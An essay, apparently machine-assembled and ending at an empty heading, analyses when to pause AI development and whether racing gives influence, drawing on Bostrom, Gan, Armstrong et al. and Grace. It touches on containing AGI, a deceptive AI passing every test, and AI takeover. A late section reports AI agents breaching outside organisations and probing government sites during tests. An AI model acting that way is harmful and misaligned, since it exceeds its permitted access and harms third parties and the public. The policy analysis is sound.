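Suppose a company brings AGI forward by two years, and takeoff lasts six months longer as a result. For the trade to be worthwhile, a late month of safety work has to be worth more than four early ones. If takeoff lasts only one month longer, that month has to be worth more than 24 early ones. If haste doesn't lengthen takeoff at all, the trade fails however valuable late months are.

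### Why a late month might be worth more, or less

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that safety work could become several times more valuable once researchers understood the threat better. When the dangerous system exists, researchers can test it, examine how it works inside and change its training, and AI can do part of the work. If safety work is several times more valuable later, giving up two early months to gain one late month would be worthwhile, but giving up 24 probably would not.

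On the other hand, late months also carry risks. Suppose a month of research near the end reduces later risk by three percentage points, but having a dangerous system around for that month adds two, so the net reduction is only one point. Rivals may also be close by then, so a company may spend an extra month on its next model instead of on safety. And an AI that can speed up safety research can probably speed up other AI research too, which may eliminate the extra time.

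The case for hastening AI also depends on what the additional late months would achieve, rather than on what the average late month achieves. If researchers make most of their discoveries in the first three months with a new system, and takeoff already gives them a year, a thirteenth month adds little.

### The simplest timing rule

Suppose people could launch superintelligent AI now or spend longer making it safer. Waiting reduces the risk from the launch itself (a step risk), but the risk from other dangers accumulates in the meantime (a state risk). Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

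Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly rate at which other dangers strike before the launch. Let *r* be the risk that a launch at time *t* ends in catastrophe. The chance of lasting until *t* and then launching safely is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*).

Differentiating this gives e^(−*mt*) × (−*r*′ − *m*(1 − *r*)), where *r*′ is the rate at which the launch risk changes, a negative number while safety improves. The result is positive, and waiting is worthwhile, as long as

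−*r*′/(1 − *r*) > *m*.

People should wait as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background danger lowers it.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. In the first year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% by about two percentage points, a relative increase of 2.5%. An average person with 40 years left to live has a background risk of death of 1/40 a year, which is also 2.5%. Waiting therefore gains this person nothing, and the rule is to launch now, at a 20% risk.

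If a civilisation faces a background hazard of only 0.1% a year, it should wait until 0.1*r*/(1 − *r*) falls to 0.001, which happens when *r* is about 1%. If *r* starts at 20%, this takes ln(20.2)/0.1, or about 30 years.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Both calculations assume the same launch risk and the same safety progress, so the gap between "now" and "in 30 years" comes only from whose survival each one counts.

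The rule strangely implies that if safety research stops making progress, so that −*r*′ is zero, people should launch immediately, however high the risk. This follows from assuming that the background hazard never falls and that only superintelligence can remove it. For an individual, medicine could also reduce the hazard. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then mean roughly five years of mortality at the present rate and 45 years at a tenth of it. That is equivalent to less than ten years at the present rate, so a launch in 50 years might be the better choice.

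### How long an individual should wait

Bostrom builds on the same trade-off, but he counts the years of life that people alive today can expect and deliberately leaves out future generations. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. With so many years to gain, he finds that launching immediately is better than never launching unless the risk exceeds 97%, though this result depends heavily on whose interests count.

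The question of when to launch has less extreme answers. If the launch risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *k*, his formula for the best delay is

(1/*k*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

where *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 and *m*₁ the later one of 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best time is now. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
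|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | Now | Now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Now | Now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Now | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9 years | 5 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are usually in the middle of a row, where safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The entry for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year is "now", so by this standard people should accept that risk of extinction immediately because it is falling too slowly.

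These dates depend on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the centuries after a safe launch count for less, and the best delay for a 50% risk that falls 5% a year grows from 9 years to 15. Bostrom also finds that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer. The best delay is shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Once that life is good enough, however, improving it further hardly changes the best delay, which then depends mainly on the chance of surviving to enjoy it.

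### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

All these calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models drop this assumption and provide the best available argument for hastening AI to gain safer months.

He divides the time before launch into phases. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Once it arrives, they can work on the real system, with its help, and they progress very rapidly for weeks or months. About a year of fast progress follows. By then they have found the easier solutions, so progress returns to roughly its original rate for several years and finally becomes very slow.

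The phases are plausible, but nobody knows how fast progress would be in each. The next table uses invented rates to illustrate the reasoning. It assumes that AGI would normally arrive in five years and that launching it today would carry a 40% risk. Safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5% a year before AGI exists, by half in the first year after that and by a quarter in the second. Hurrying makes AGI arrive two years sooner. The last two columns use the earlier background hazards, 1/40 for a person and 0.1% for a civilisation.

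| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person lives to see a safe launch | Chance that civilisation does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, no pause | Year 5 | 31% | 61% | 69% |
| Hurry, no pause | Year 3 | 34% | 61% | 66% |
| Hurry, then pause for two years | Year 5 | 13% | 77% | 87% |
| Normal pace, then pause for two years | Year 7 | 12% | 74% | 88% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the pause, which reduces the risk at launch from about a third to about an eighth, with or without haste. Given a two-year pause, hurrying brings the launch forward by two years but makes it slightly more dangerous. As a result, the average person gains almost three points and civilisation loses about one.

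Haste makes the launch safer only if the launch date is fixed. If something forces a launch in year 5, hurrying gives researchers two years with the real system instead of none, and the risk falls from 31% to 13%. Each late month gained then replaces one early month, so it only has to be worth more than that one month. In the overhang argument, two years of haste might add six months of takeoff, so a late month would have to be worth more than four early ones. At the rates in the example, the first year with AGI reduces the risk as much as 13.5 earlier years would, because it halves the risk and 0.95^13.5 is about 0.5. The second year with AGI is worth about 5.6 earlier years.

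It is hard to think of anything that would force a launch in year 5 but allow a pause from year 3. The best candidate is a rival who will finish in year 5 whatever the leader does, and so won't speed up in response to the leader's haste.

Bostrom's calculations support short pauses. Over a wide range of assumptions, he finds that people should wait a few months to a few years after AGI becomes available before launching it. When he also lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in many cases is to launch earlier than would have happened by default. In some others, it is to hurry to AGI and then pause. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

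People who want to build AI faster could easily quote the first half of that phrase and forget the second. Bostrom thinks the arrival date of AGI may be hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He expects people to have more choice over the length of the pause, and he expects small changes to it to matter more. If so, someone with limited influence should work on making a pause possible rather than on speeding up AGI. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

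### If the pause fails

Haste can be the worse choice even for someone who cares only about people alive today, if it makes the pause less likely to hold. Suppose that in the example a pause has an 80% chance of holding if AGI arrives at the normal pace. The average person then has about a 72% chance of living to see a safe launch. Hurrying does as well only if the pause still has at least a 66% chance of holding. The chance could fall below that if haste leaves governments with fewer laws in place or makes rivals less willing to stop.

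Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading developer can stop on its own and use its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and can't easily become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. That also keeps it short, and he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, but if it exempts national security, the work may move into military projects with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. An international ban could avoid that problem, but it would need strict enforcement, and if it lasted too long, no country would be left to continue development.

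A pause can also come too early or last too long. If governments stop development too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to do it again when it matters. A pause can last too long because nobody wants to be the one who ends it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Launching today seems frightening and launching tomorrow seems acceptable, so the launch is postponed each day. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single project or an international body without rivals might be prone to it.

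A fast takeoff threatens the plan in a different way. In these models, AGI stays safely in a laboratory, where people study it, until a single launch. Bostrom acknowledges that real deployment may be gradual but expects his main points to carry over. They may not if AI improves itself within weeks. Suppose researchers use AGI for their ordinary work, and it becomes superintelligent in six weeks. If the company takes four weeks to notice that it has AGI and two more to agree to stop, the AI will already be superintelligent when the pause begins. The plan therefore requires developers to recognise AGI when it appears and stop it from improving itself while they study it, which they would have years to learn to do in a slow takeoff.

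He allows for the danger outside the laboratory to grow during the pause, since systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. In his calculations, doubling everyone's death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But a higher death rate understates these threats, because a war or an engineered plague could also destroy the institutions maintaining the pause.

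#### What tests can add

Late months may also be valuable because researchers can find out how dangerous the system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk is unknown at first and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time.

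Ignoring the improvements between tests, a single pass lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%, because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. People can therefore launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad, which they couldn't do with a fixed launch date. The best policy in this model is usually a short delay, or a longer one if the system turns out to be dangerous.

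Whether time for safety work is worth more later depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones, and on somebody being willing to delay a profitable launch after a failure. The first condition would not hold for an AI that could deceive its testers in the way Yudkowsky fears, because it would pass every time. Bostrom calls the second condition crucial.

### A limit on risk and a deadline

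Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in the November 2026 working paper whether a regulator can keep two promises about a leading AI company. The first is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. The second is a deadline for each new level of AI, so that a rival can't overtake the company. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

The model covers the period from automated coding to AI that is better than top human experts, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take 18 months at full speed. The company devotes half of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The danger includes state risk and step risk, and safety knowledge reduces both.

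At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, and staying in the final situation for another month would carry a risk of about 70%.

The 75% also comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters reached both numbers by judgement. The estimate of how productive safety research is comes from another of the group's judgements, that independent checks on each company's risk, backed by a government limit, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this as equivalent to a one-year pause and worked backwards to estimate that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all the danger still to come. The results below assume these guesses are right. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and then checked the output.

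#### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

The main scenario sets a ceiling of just under 5% a month on the combined risk from three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, even if development stopped there. Researchers therefore have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all of its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

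The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Adding the 18 months of development gives a limit of 30 months. The safety research needs 17.2 months if it is as productive as Gan assumes, so it fits. If it is less than 57% as productive (17.2/30), it can't be finished in time under any schedule.

One policy that can keep them is for the company to spend a year entirely on safety research, without making its AI any more capable. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, reaching each level exactly a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so the delay gives it four times as much at each level. Development that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety.

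This works as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% at exactly 69%, and to 2% at the full assumed productivity. Comparing 8% with 75% slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% is based on more productive safety research.

The table compares this policy with two less demanding versions. One includes the year of learning but gives safety research only its usual 5% during the replay. The other is the least demanding version that satisfies both promises at the assumed productivity.

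| Policy | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Lowest productivity at which the policy keeps both promises | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | – | None |
| Learn for a year, usual safety work afterwards | 9% | 108% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, 40% of computing power on safety afterwards | 8% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Learn for a year, all spare computing power on safety afterwards | 2% | 69% | 13% |

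Customers would get nothing until month 30. The average loss is only 13% because AI services are worth so much more in the remaining years. A company that turned away every customer for that long would lose its income well before month 30, and the model leaves out who would pay for its chips. Even the policy with the smallest loss gives up about half of the services over the first two years.

A longer takeoff also increases the loss. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the same kind of policy leaves customers without service for 48 of the 60 months, and the loss rises from 13% to 43%. But there is more time to learn, so the promises become a little easier to keep, and productivity of 59% is enough.

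The low chance of catastrophe comes from the knowledge rather than the ceiling, since a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would still face a total risk of 77%. If research is weak enough, a strict ceiling can increase the total risk, because the company has to wait so long to meet it. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the company to a slower pace raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, because the company spends more time with each dangerous model.

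#### When a month is worth most

Gan also calculates what an extra month of safety research is worth at different points. The month removes a share of the danger still ahead, but the company keeps its current model for a month longer. At the start, the month is very valuable because almost all the danger is ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. Its value then falls steadily and, at the usual level of safety research, becomes negative just before month 16 of the 18. By then, the current model is already deadly and not much danger remains to prevent.

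This contradicts the idea that later months are worth more, at least within takeoff. The result follows mostly from assuming that research is equally productive throughout and that old lessons still apply to new models. Gan also tests dropping these assumptions. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half of the knowledge also becomes useless along the way, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to just after month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. This gain is small given how much the assumptions favour waiting.

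The ceiling can also rule out the best date to start a pause, since a late pause can't undo a month when the risk was already above the ceiling. In the same case, with a ceiling about three times the original, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both conditions. With the original ceiling, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

### How the two kinds of advice compare

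Bostrom would pause near the end, when AGI is available but not yet in wide use. In most of Gan's cases, a company should pause near the beginning of takeoff. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions about the risk during the pause. Bostrom assumes that an AGI in the laboratory causes no catastrophe before launch, so developers can safely stop and study it then. Gan assumes that a strong model is dangerous as soon as it exists, so the company should do its learning before it has one.

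Bostrom's timing makes more sense if developers can reliably contain an AGI, and Gan's if they can't. Researchers won't know which is true until they have such a system, when it will be too late to pause earlier. That is a good reason to take at least part of the pause early, especially since doing so loses only three points in the case most favourable to waiting.

Bostrom and Gan may also agree more than they seem to. Bostrom chooses not to define AGI precisely, and someone could reasonably apply the word to Gan's starting point, AI that automates all software engineering. A year of learning at that stage would then be a pause just after AGI arrives. On this reading, both recommend pausing once AI is good enough to help with safety research but before it is strong enough to take over.

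Bostrom's argument for hurrying depends mostly on the people who would otherwise die waiting, and it requires a pause that holds. Gan's model begins when AI can already automate coding, so it gives no reason to reach that point sooner. It does include one task that people could start now, measuring how much safety research reduces risk. If a regulator could rule out safety research productivity below Gan's assumed value, instead of allowing for productivity as low as 69% of it, keeping both promises would mean giving up about 4% of five years' services rather than 13%.

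## Whether being ahead gives influence over the outcome

A company can pause development for a year of safety research only if no rival overtakes it in the meantime. Many people at AI companies therefore conclude that careful developers should be ahead when the dangerous period begins. Anthropic describes its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI should behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

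OpenAI gave a similar reason in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). We can call this the replacement argument: if a company stopped, someone worse would take its place. If each of these companies believes it is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong.

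The argument works best for a company that doesn't make its rivals hurry. Suppose three companies, one more careful than the others, are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company is first and 20% if either of the others is, so the average is just under 17%. If the careful company leaves the race, the average rises to 20%. But if the competition it adds by staying raises every company's risk by a fifth, to 12% and 24%, the average is also 20% when it stays, so staying doesn't reduce the risk.

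Careful companies may well add to the competition to build AI. Astral Codex Ten recounts that people worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted to avoid a race and hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, could go slowly. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, and in 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which was meant to put more emphasis on safety. All three companies now compete.

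Early leads haven't lasted either. Within a few months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable systems, and little-known start-ups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. Alexander concluded that this research gave nobody a commanding lead and only moved everyone forward together.

### What a lead is worth at different speeds

People who want to stay ahead often think of a lead as time they can spend later. A company two years ahead could pause now and spend the two years studying chatbots, or pause later and spend them studying AI that can invent weapons. How much the later pause achieves depends on the speed of takeoff. The table shows what happens with a 12-month lead if takeoff lasts equally long for every developer.

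| | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Closest rival's position when the leader reaches superintelligence | Six months short of human-level AI | One year short of superintelligence |
| Length of the leader's takeoff if it spends the whole lead on a pause | 18 months | 16 years |

In a fast takeoff, a 12-month lead may decide the outcome. The leader has superintelligence before its rival has human-level AI, and it could triple the length of takeoff and still be ahead. In a slow takeoff, the rival's systems are almost as good as the leader's throughout, and pausing for a year adds only 7% to the time available.

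However, a fast takeoff leaves little time to decide to use the lead. A company board that meets quarterly would meet about twice during a six-month takeoff. The lead could also disappear at any time, since a thief who stole the model's weights would catch up in a day.

The lead is probably less than 12 months. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China agreed to pause too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up, roughly four times as long.

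In a second working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize by about 8%. On that assumption, a company one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. A lead of four to eight months would give it a 40% to 48% chance, which is useful but well short of control.

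If each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger, as in Gan's earlier paper, a developer that used four to eight months of its lead for this research would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to between 63% and 50%. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the small risk during the pause and any danger from the developer's rivals.

### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a precaution level, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to rule out disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill level minus its precaution level. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's precaution level.

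The result also depends on enmity, which measures how much a team would mind a rival's safe success. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows that one team is 0.3 ahead in skill and that enmity is 1. If the leader takes precautions above 0.3, a rival who takes none could overtake it, so it stops at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the rival has less reason to gamble, so the leader can double its precautions to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

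The next table applies the model to teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with enmity at 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill, even their own | Average chance of disaster if everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If nobody knows who is best, more teams still increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Information about where the teams stand also increases the danger, because a team that learns it is only slightly ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to keep its lead. The danger is lower if teams differ more in skill, since skipping precautions then rarely changes who wins.

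In this model, a careful company that joins a race between two others raises the chance of disaster. The model assumes that every team cares equally about safety, so this result doesn't refute the replacement argument, but it does show how much extra caution the newcomer needs to offset the added competition.

Real people also take more risks when they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attribute the unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. But participants put only themselves at risk, while an AI catastrophe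 would hit everyone, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a shared danger.

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, though it might help if knowing where rivals stand makes a race more dangerous. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could afford the chips to compete at the frontier today.

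### Whether anyone has to race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questions whether AI development is a race of this kind. She starts with a game in which two players have ten units of value each. Building a weapon uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table shows one player's average result.

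| | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If there is no risk of destruction, the players face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. If destruction is certain, neither has a reason to build. At a 50% risk, each player wants to copy the other, so a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too.

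With these payoffs, mutual restraint can hold if the risk is above 45%. If destruction means losing 100 units instead of ten, restraint can hold at any risk above about 8%. But a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build at any risk up to 90%, however bad destruction would be, because the rival already exposes both players to the full risk and, by assumption, a second builder adds none.

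#### The reply about rival states

Many people in the United States believe they face a rival who will build transformative AI even if they stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American Enterprise Institute article which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the article cited the Chinese company Alibaba's announced plan to invest over $53 billion to reach superintelligence. On this view it doesn't matter that everyone would prefer mutual restraint, because nobody can rely on it.

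Grace answers that racing may not be the best response even then. In one of her examples, AI that doesn't share human goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is racing with no safety work and would be somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of that work also makes the rival safer. In her model, putting everything into safety is still the best choice, because a safer victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory for oneself.

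The result depends on rivals using each other's safety research. This is plausible for published methods that are easy to apply, but less so for burdensome precautions that a racing developer would rather skip.

Grace also thinks people underestimate other countries' willingness to cooperate. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China wouldn't, China can propose a mutual slowdown and expect agreement. Countries have also refrained from pursuing valuable technologies without a treaty. Cloning and genetically modifying people are rare almost everywhere, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. These cases show that restraint is possible, but countries had no reason to expect military supremacy within a few years from cloning, as they might from transformative AI.

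Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a government can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed when deciding whether to race. The history of the atomic bomb is some evidence for this, since the mere fear that Germany was building one made the Allies hurry.

### How a lead can undermine an agreement

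Roussel and colleagues extend this reasoning to two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state can race, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and develop AI with full precautions. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost of catastrophe can be any multiple of that. Depending on the cost and the size of the lead, the states end up in one of four situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.
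- In "Preemption", both race because each fears being overtaken.
- In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

The table uses their formulas to calculate how severe a catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause. It assumes that the winner takes all the benefits and that technological uncertainty is low. In the last column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

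| | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Suppose two rival states both think catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they are equally advanced, they could keep a mutual pause, because each prefers to pause if the other does. If one is well ahead, it will pause, but the follower will race. A large lead makes the leader more willing to be careful and the follower less willing, so a country that builds one may lose an agreement it could have had at parity.

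At a cost of 10, both states pause in both columns. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity would put the cost at least that high, so the disagreement is mostly about whether political leaders believe superintelligence could do so. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite polls, warnings from scientists and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, but these are weak evidence about what a president would do in a crisis.

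A fast takeoff probably makes racing more attractive, because the winner has more time alone with superintelligence. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory instead of none, equal states can keep a mutual pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier to keep, because each state is less sure that racing would bring victory.

The model overstates the benefits of pausing because it assumes that a state that pauses keeps developing AI with full precautions, so a mutual pause always ends with someone building a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would only give people time to look for a safe method. Each state in the model also decides only once, while real governments could watch each other and change course.

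### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Gan models competition between three companies in one country. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. As in Gan's earlier paper, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

In this model, three companies bound by a single rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced the expected danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing the others would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. This is partly because it counts only the danger to itself, a third of the total, but much more because it fears losing the prize to a rival.

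| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company nearly stops and the others respond | 35% at each of the others | 57% |
| All three follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |
| The same, but with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |

When one company holds back alone, the risk falls by 18 points, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. This weakens the hope that a careful leader can make an industry safe by example, but it also counts against the claim that stopping alone makes the world less safe. The companies in Gan's model are equally careful, though, so the model doesn't test what happens if the safest one drops out.

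The last row shows why a country's lead matters even when its companies cooperate. Under the best rule, development takes 69 months, and a foreign rival would overtake all three companies long before the end. Even a 12-month delay exceeds the estimated lead of four to eight months. The companies could do better within those 12 months by moving more computing power to safety research, but this model fixes safety's share at 5%.

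In the model, companies race harder when takeoff is faster. With equally strong competition, they use 95% of their computing power for capability research, the most the model allows, if takeoff would last 9 or 12 months at normal effort. They use 33% if it would last 36 months. They also race harder when there are more of them. Two companies use 11% and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four use 95% and face an 81% chance.

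Gan's model assumes that companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and Gan chose the strength of competition to produce this, so that strength is not a finding. The size of the danger is also a guess. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the fear of losing the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average.

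Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model, openness increases the danger, but there it means knowing rivals' positions, which lets companies calculate how many corners to cut. Companies that share all their discoveries have no separate positions. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, and it would end the influence that a careful company hoped to gain from being ahead.

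### What the leading companies did in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promised stricter safeguards for any model that crossed them. The company has said it hoped to use its position to get rivals to copy the policy and governments to act once models reached the thresholds.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results in February and reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require something like them. Anthropic was judging its own success, but the copying did happen, and it is probably the best evidence that a leading developer can influence others.

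The hoped-for agreement at the thresholds didn't happen. Anthropic's tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one, and studies of whether AI could help people make biological weapons took so long that stronger models came out before the studies ended. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Being at the frontier gave Anthropic better evidence of the danger, but the evidence wasn't clear enough to persuade people who had other priorities.

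The company then weakened its promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

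People disagree about how much of a reversal this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the post pointed to an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed" and made no exception for rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the change as abandoning many previous commitments.

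Competition overrode the promise before its hardest test, since Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The new policy includes some commitments that apply if the company can be confident its competitors are doing the same. That is a reasonable offer to rivals who would stop if others did, but it gives no protection against a rival who wouldn't.

#### Incidents and pauses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's caution was supposed to justify their place in the race, but the events of July 2026 cast doubt on how careful they are. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A less careful company might still have had worse accidents or kept quiet about them.

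Both companies then held back some of their work. Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved a release planned for October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

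These pauses count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. Both companies gave up valuable time without any agreement that rivals would do the same, but their agents had already caused trouble by then. On 3 September, between its two training pauses, OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, although it restricted access to the most dangerous abilities.

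It isn't clear that being ahead made the pauses possible. Meta was not among the leaders, but it also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Fear of lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing accident can make any company pause.

#### Calls for a common pace

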